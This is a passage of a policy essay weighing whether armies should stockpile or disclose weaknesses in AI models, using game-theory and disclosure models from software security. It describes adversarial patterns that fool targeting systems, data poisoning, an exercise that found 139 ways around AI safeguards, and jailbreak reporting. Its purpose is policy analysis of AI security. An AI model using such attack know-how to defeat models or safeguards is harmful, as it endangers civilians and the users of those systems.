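| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the weapon | 50 | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| Loss to own forces | −18 | −30 | −3 | −5 |
| Loss to allies and civilians | −60 | −60 | −60 | −10 |
| Total | −28 | −60 | −13 | −10 |

With a fix that removes 40% of the weakness, secrecy wins. With one that removes 90%, disclosure wins narrowly, and the two choices are equal at about 86%. (All the totals are negative because this army has more to lose from the weakness than to gain. Keeping the secret without fixing anything would score −40.)

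The case for secrecy is therefore stronger when a fix leaves most of the weakness in place, because publication then mainly gives rivals an attack that still works. With the 40% fix, secrecy is the better choice once publication raises the rival's chance from 30% to just over 32%. With the 90% fix, that chance would have to rise above 60%.

The result also depends on whose losses the army counts. If it ignores allies and civilians, C is zero and disclosure can never be the better choice, however good the fix.

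### Warning people privately

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes coordinated disclosure, the usual compromise in computer security. Whoever finds a weakness tells the system's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to repair it.

Suppose the army could warn everyone who uses a vulnerable model without the rival learning anything from the warnings. Then r′ would equal r, and disclosure would score −24 with the 40% fix and −4 with the 90% fix. Both beat secrecy, because rC is 60 and qA is 50. In this example, the only reason for secrecy is the risk that a warning will reach the rival.

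That danger is small if three companies maintain every copy of the model, but large if thousands of strangers have downloaded it. The delay probably does little harm. CyberScoop reports a RAND study in which outsiders had found only 0.87% of a given stock of secret software flaws after 90 days, a common deadline for makers to produce a patch.

### Weapons that work once

A is a fixed number in this comparison, but a weakness is worth much more in a major war than in a border skirmish. An army may therefore save it for a major war, because once it is used, the enemy can collect examples of the attack and retrain its system, which tends to remove the weakness.

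Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when saving a secret weapon pays. They define **persistence** (P) as the chance that the weapon will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it, and **stealth** (S) as the chance that it will still work if its owner does. The owner sets a threshold and uses the weapon only when the stakes reach it. The weapon's value is then:

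V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the yearly discount factor. A typical w of 0.9 means that a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and a counter-AI pattern has a stealth of only 0.1. If its persistence is 0.9, the best policy is to wait for stakes of 16 or more, which gives a value of 18.6, compared with 11.5 for using it at the first opportunity. If its persistence is 0.3, the best threshold falls to 4, and waiting raises the value only from 11.5 to 11.8.

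Persistence depends on how often the enemy changes its models. A drone unit that updates its software every few weeks may remove a weakness by accident, so an attacker has little reason to wait. Holding a weapon in reserve makes more sense against a missile that carries the same model for ten years. An annual persistence of 0.9 leaves a 59% chance that the weapon still works after five years, while a persistence of 0.3 leaves 0.2%. The value of q in the earlier comparison has to include this decay.

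Axelrod and Iliev think China wasted an economic weapon of this kind in 2010, when it cut off exports of rare-earth minerals while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines outside China, so the threat would not work as well again.

Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* proposed a rival calculation that needs fewer hard-to-measure quantities. Errata Security (2017), a computer security blog, raises a more basic objection, arguing that governments don't stockpile software flaws at all. It says the US government buys flaws mainly for immediate use and uses almost all of them within six months. The blog offers no evidence for those figures and acknowledges that the subject is top secret.

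Both accounts could be right about different weapons. The stakes in spying stay fairly steady from day to day, and Axelrod and Iliev themselves recommend using a weakness immediately when the stakes are constant. A pattern that hides tanks from a targeting system has little use before fighting begins, so a battlefield AI weakness is more likely than an ordinary software flaw to remain unused.

### When a quiet fix gives the secret away

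*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) considered secret software patching but set it aside because it "would arouse suspicion of adversaries". An army that retrains its own models can hide a fix more easily because it doesn't need to release a public patch. But the fix still leaves traces. An enemy who captures one drone from before the retraining and one from after can compare their models and look for what changed. The pictures used for retraining are also a record of the attack, and contractors may hold copies.

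If the enemy learns the secret this way, it can repair its own models and use the attack on everyone who was never warned. In the earlier example, that outcome scores −100 with either fix. With the 40% fix, secrecy would still be the better choice if the chance of such a leak were below 44%.

This assumes that the army never notices the leak. If it notices at once and publishes the weakness, it ends up in about the same position as if it had published at the start. The NSA reportedly took a similar step when it warned Microsoft after the theft of EternalBlue. The greatest danger is therefore a leak that goes undetected for months while civilians remain unprotected.

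An army could better hide its knowledge of an AI weakness by leaving some of its own systems unfixed. Moore and colleagues recall that the Allies in the Second World War let some German attacks succeed to avoid revealing what they had learned from code-breaking and radar. Leaving systems unfixed would lower f for the army's own troops, and some of them might die as a result.

### Rivals who find the weakness themselves

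Secrecy protects people only while rivals don't know the weakness. In the RAND study, outsiders had found about 5.7% of a stock of software flaws after one year and 40% after 14 years. At 5.7% a year, it would take six years to reach the 30% chance in the example, even if every outsider who found the flaw were a hostile army. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concluded that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a review board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose.

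The RAND study put the average life of a flaw at 6.9 years, but in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, estimated about one year, with a maximum of three.

All these figures come from a time when people did the searching. CEPA points out that an AI model such as Anthropic's Mythos can find in hours flaws that would take a skilled researcher months. Two countries with similar AI tools may well find the same flaws within weeks of each other, so the old rates are probably too low for today's software.

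The choice depends heavily on the risk of rediscovery. If the chance that the rival would use the weakness without publication were 50% instead of 30%, secrecy would score −80 with the 40% fix, against −60 for disclosure. The two options score the same when that chance is about 42%.

Nobody appears to have measured how often rivals independently rediscover AI weaknesses, and rediscovery is hard to define in this case. A rival's engineers are unlikely to compute the same paint pattern as the army, but they could easily compute a different one that fools the same model. Publishing the army's pattern would then teach the rival little, which weakens the case for secrecy. Publishing would also do less to protect civilians, because a model retrained against one pattern may still be fooled by the other. Disclosure is most useful when the army has found a general method that a rival is likely to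 find too and that a single defence can stop.

### When both sides can keep secrets

So far the rival's behaviour has been a fixed chance, but a rival also decides what to do with the weaknesses it finds. Moore and colleagues studied this as a game between two states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw either stores it as a weapon or reports it to the maker, who repairs it at once. If only one state holds the flaw, that state gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both hold it, neither has an advantage. As long as nobody reports the flaw, criminals can use it too, so each state also loses an amount δ (delta) between 0 and 1.

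Both states reporting every flaw they find is stable only if δ reaches 1. Suppose one state knows that the other always reports what it finds. If the first state discovers an unreported flaw, it can conclude that the other hasn't found it. It can then safely store the flaw, since at worst the other state will find it later and have it repaired.

Two equally skilled states tolerate less public harm (δ) when they are more likely to find the same flaws. If the chance that the other state finds the same flaw is 10%, which Moore and colleagues consider realistic for Windows, both store flaws until δ exceeds 0.82. The limit falls to 0.33 at 50% and to about 0.05 at 90%. Above the limit, one state reports flaws and the other keeps storing them. In a second version of the game, where states attack, a state that is more likely to strike first always stores flaws, whatever its skill.

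These results explain why good intentions may not be enough, but the game differs from the AI case in two ways. It assumes that repairs are complete, so reporting a flaw makes everyone safe, whereas the fixes available for AI are partial and reporting achieves less. The game also assumes that a state cannot both protect itself and keep the weapon. With AI, a state can do both by quietly fixing its own systems, which removes much of its own reason to report. Both differences make secrecy more tempting for AI than for software.

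The game has only two players and no allies, and its attacks always succeed, so it is better evidence about incentives than about what any government does.

### The case for openness

Security specialists have argued against relying on secrecy, or "security by obscurity", since the 19th century. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Hall and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but say that relying on secrecy is risky at best and creates a false sense of security at worst.

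Supporters of publication point out that the danger lies in the flaw itself, so hiding one attack leaves the flaw in place for the next person to find. Publication also lets other designers avoid the same mistake and many people look for a remedy.

The comparison above leaves out that last benefit because it uses the same value of f for secrecy and disclosure. A few cleared engineers working in secret might remove 40% of a weakness, while researchers around the world might remove more. If publication raised f above 72%, disclosure would be better for the army than a secret 40% fix, even though it would also help the rival.

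It's uncertain how often this would happen. Published defences for image models have a poor record, as GARD's reference tests showed. Hall and colleagues also cite Schneier's warning that open software is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws that are found. The argument for openness is therefore strong where many capable people are working on a solvable problem, but weaker for a drone's private model that nobody outside the army can examine.

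Kerckhoffs told armies not to depend on secrecy for their own safety. An army can follow that advice and still keep quiet about a weakness in the enemy's system. The two conflict only when other people's systems have the same weakness.

### Offices with different budgets

In an army, one office plans attacks and another protects equipment, each with its own budget and measures of success. The attacking office mainly considers the first row of the table. It would lose 45 of its 50 points if the 90% fix were published, even though publishing is the better choice overall, and it would lose more if the fix were more effective.

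The protecting office also does slightly better under secrecy, as long as it receives the quiet fix. It loses 18 points instead of 30 with the poorer fix, and 3 instead of 5 with the better one. Neither office's budget counts the losses of allies and civilians, shown in the third row. The better fix saves them 50 points if the army publishes it.

The two offices are more likely to disagree about whether to make the quiet fix at all. The attackers may fear that retraining hundreds of vehicles will expose the secret. The defenders would have to pay for the retraining, perhaps without clearance to know exactly why it is needed. If the offices do nothing, the total is −40, which is 12 points below secrecy with the poorer fix and 27 points below secrecy with the better one.

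The Pentagon has had this problem before, in cyber warfare. *Summer Study on Autonomy*, by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomous systems faster and prepare to counter the enemy's. In a passage quoted in The Fiscal Times' *Pentagon Scientists Worry the US Is Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, the study says most of the US cyber effort had gone into attack, without matching attention to protecting American systems. At the time, the Pentagon was spending large sums on patches. In 2019 Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, said that less than 1% of AI research money went to security (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). That figure is too old to describe current budgets.

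### Evidence that states stockpile AI weaknesses

No public document appears to show that any state keeps a stock of AI weaknesses for use as weapons. There is much better evidence that states stockpile software flaws, including leaked NSA tools and a RAND study of the costs of a US Marine Corps programme called Joint Cyber Weapons. In that study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimate that keeping at least five working weapons would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years, or $5–15 million per weapon per year. US officials have long refused to reveal the size of the country's whole stock, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*.

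The closest American evidence on AI is advice from the Defense Science Board (2020), which told the Pentagon to protect its own autonomous systems and to "discover and prepare to exploit vulnerabilities and brittleness in adversary systems". The board defined countering autonomy broadly, to include poisoning data, confusing sensors and making operators lose trust in their machines, as well as ordinary bombing. But its task force struggled to find American programmes for this, apart from the many that deal with drones. The public summary omits the recommendation on intelligence on the grounds that it is sensitive.

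That advice is six years old, and US spending has changed since. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* lists a new Army project for 2026 called "Counter AI App Research". Its description mentions trustworthy AI and countering adversarial threats, which sounds more like defence than the attack its name suggests. The project's share of a $13.7 million budget request is not stated. SABER's toolkit could be used for attack or defence, and the Chinese articles on counter-AI describe methods but don't mention any that the PLA has ready to use.

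A government can also hide AI weaknesses for political reasons. The Decoder describes an exercise at a security conference in which teams found 139 new ways around the safeguards of AI systems, including Meta's language model Llama. The US government reportedly withheld the resulting study because of political pressure. Representatives of the companies were present, so although the government failed to inform the public, this isn't evidence that it planned to use the weaknesses.

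The lack of evidence is a poor guide to what states hold, because a successful stockpile would be secret. The theory of single-use weapons also predicts that a stockpile's owner would leave the best items unused in peacetime. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low.

If such stocks exist, they may contain few finished patterns. Tierney and colleagues found that software receives minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, so weapons that exploit it need repeated revision. Retraining a model can similarly make a pattern computed for it ineffective. A state would probably do better to keep stolen models, pictures of enemy equipment, and software that can compute a new pattern quickly. Inspectors or journalists would find it hard to tell such a collection from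 the contents of a testing laboratory.

### Separate offices

One remedy is to stop attack planners from deciding alone. The Defense Science Board wanted a senior official for counter-autonomy who would be separate from the leaders building American autonomous systems, but equal to them in authority, "to ensure independent thinking". US Cyber Command, by contrast, combines attack and defence in one organisation, the arrangement that prompted Moore and colleagues' paper.

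Separating the office that protects a military's own AI from the one that attacks enemy AI would help the protecting office get its fixes made, because someone of equal rank could insist on them. Separation alone would not lead to disclosure, since both offices benefit from secrecy. Disclosure would require a third participant who represents allies and civilians and knows enough about the technology to challenge a claim that a weakness affects only the enemy. The board of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) has civilian members, but no one has said that it reviews weaknesses in AI models.

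Separate offices can share too little, especially if the attackers classify a weakness above the vehicle engineers' clearance. The Defense Science Board also recommended a Pentagon-wide community for both autonomy and counter-autonomy, modelled on the existing one for stealth and ways of detecting it. This might help the two sides exchange what they learn.

### Review deadlines

A decision to keep a weakness secret can become wrong over time. Suppose the chance that an attack using it succeeds falls by a fifth each year as the enemy updates its models. After three years, q has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.26, while the danger to everyone else remains. The fix then has to remove only about 64% of the weakness, instead of 86%, for disclosure to be the better choice. The military could catch this change by reviewing the decision each year.

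In *Disclose or Exploit?*, Chen, Han and colleagues model a game in which two countries decide whether to use each new flaw and for how long before reporting it. A country can gain from both using and reporting a flaw if it reports the flaw before its rival does. The researchers built a prototype program to advise officials, and in simulations a country that followed their method did better than one that always reported flaws or always used them. The simulations used statistics about software from other sources, so they give no figures for AI.

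Some people want a deadline for disclosing flaws. Dark Reading's *To Stockpile or Not to Stockpile Zero-Days?* quotes the argument that disclosing flaws after a limited period would destroy their value as weapons for everyone, without a treaty or inspectors, and that other states might follow. Disclosure would be less effective for AI, because after a 40% fix, 60% of the weakness would remain and every army would know about it. In Moore and colleagues' game, a state gains by storing flaws when its rival reports them, so there is also little reason to expect other states to follow.

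A forced disclosure deadline could also make armies use a weapon sooner. If disclosure will make the weapon worthless next month, its persistence is zero, and under Axelrod and Iliev's formula the army should use it however low the stakes are. A commander might use it in a minor clash and escalate the fighting. A compulsory review, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the secret, avoids most of this danger.

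### A duty to disclose weaknesses in civilian models

The most direct remedy is to require the military to tell the makers of civilian models about any weakness that affects those models. This would protect the people whose losses neither military office considers, while still letting the military keep secret a weakness that exists only in an enemy's private system.

Armed forces would benefit as well, because they increasingly depend on civilian models. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can study the public models underneath. A military can hardly fix a weakness in these systems quietly, because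 it usually can't retrain the underlying model itself. It has to tell the company or leave its own staff exposed.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026). Companies can do this better if the government tells them about the weaknesses it finds. They also need a way to receive such reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that AI companies must give outside researchers effective ways to report jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. One of its authors used simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

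The duty to report would be easy to evade if it covered only what the army already knew. An office that wanted to keep a pattern secret would have a reason not to test it on civilian models. A workable rule would require the test, assign it to a different office, and name the public models to be used for testing every new attack. Attacks often transfer between models, so many will have a fairly weak effect on a civilian model. The rule would therefore need a threshold for reporting, such as a certain loss of accuracy in a use where mistakes can injure people.

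It would also need to specify whom to warn. As Lohn and Hoffman argue, users, like makers, need a warning, especially when no patch exists. Warning the maker and the most exposed users privately would keep r′ low. When the maker has millions of anonymous users, the government would still have to choose between warning them publicly and leaving them exposed.
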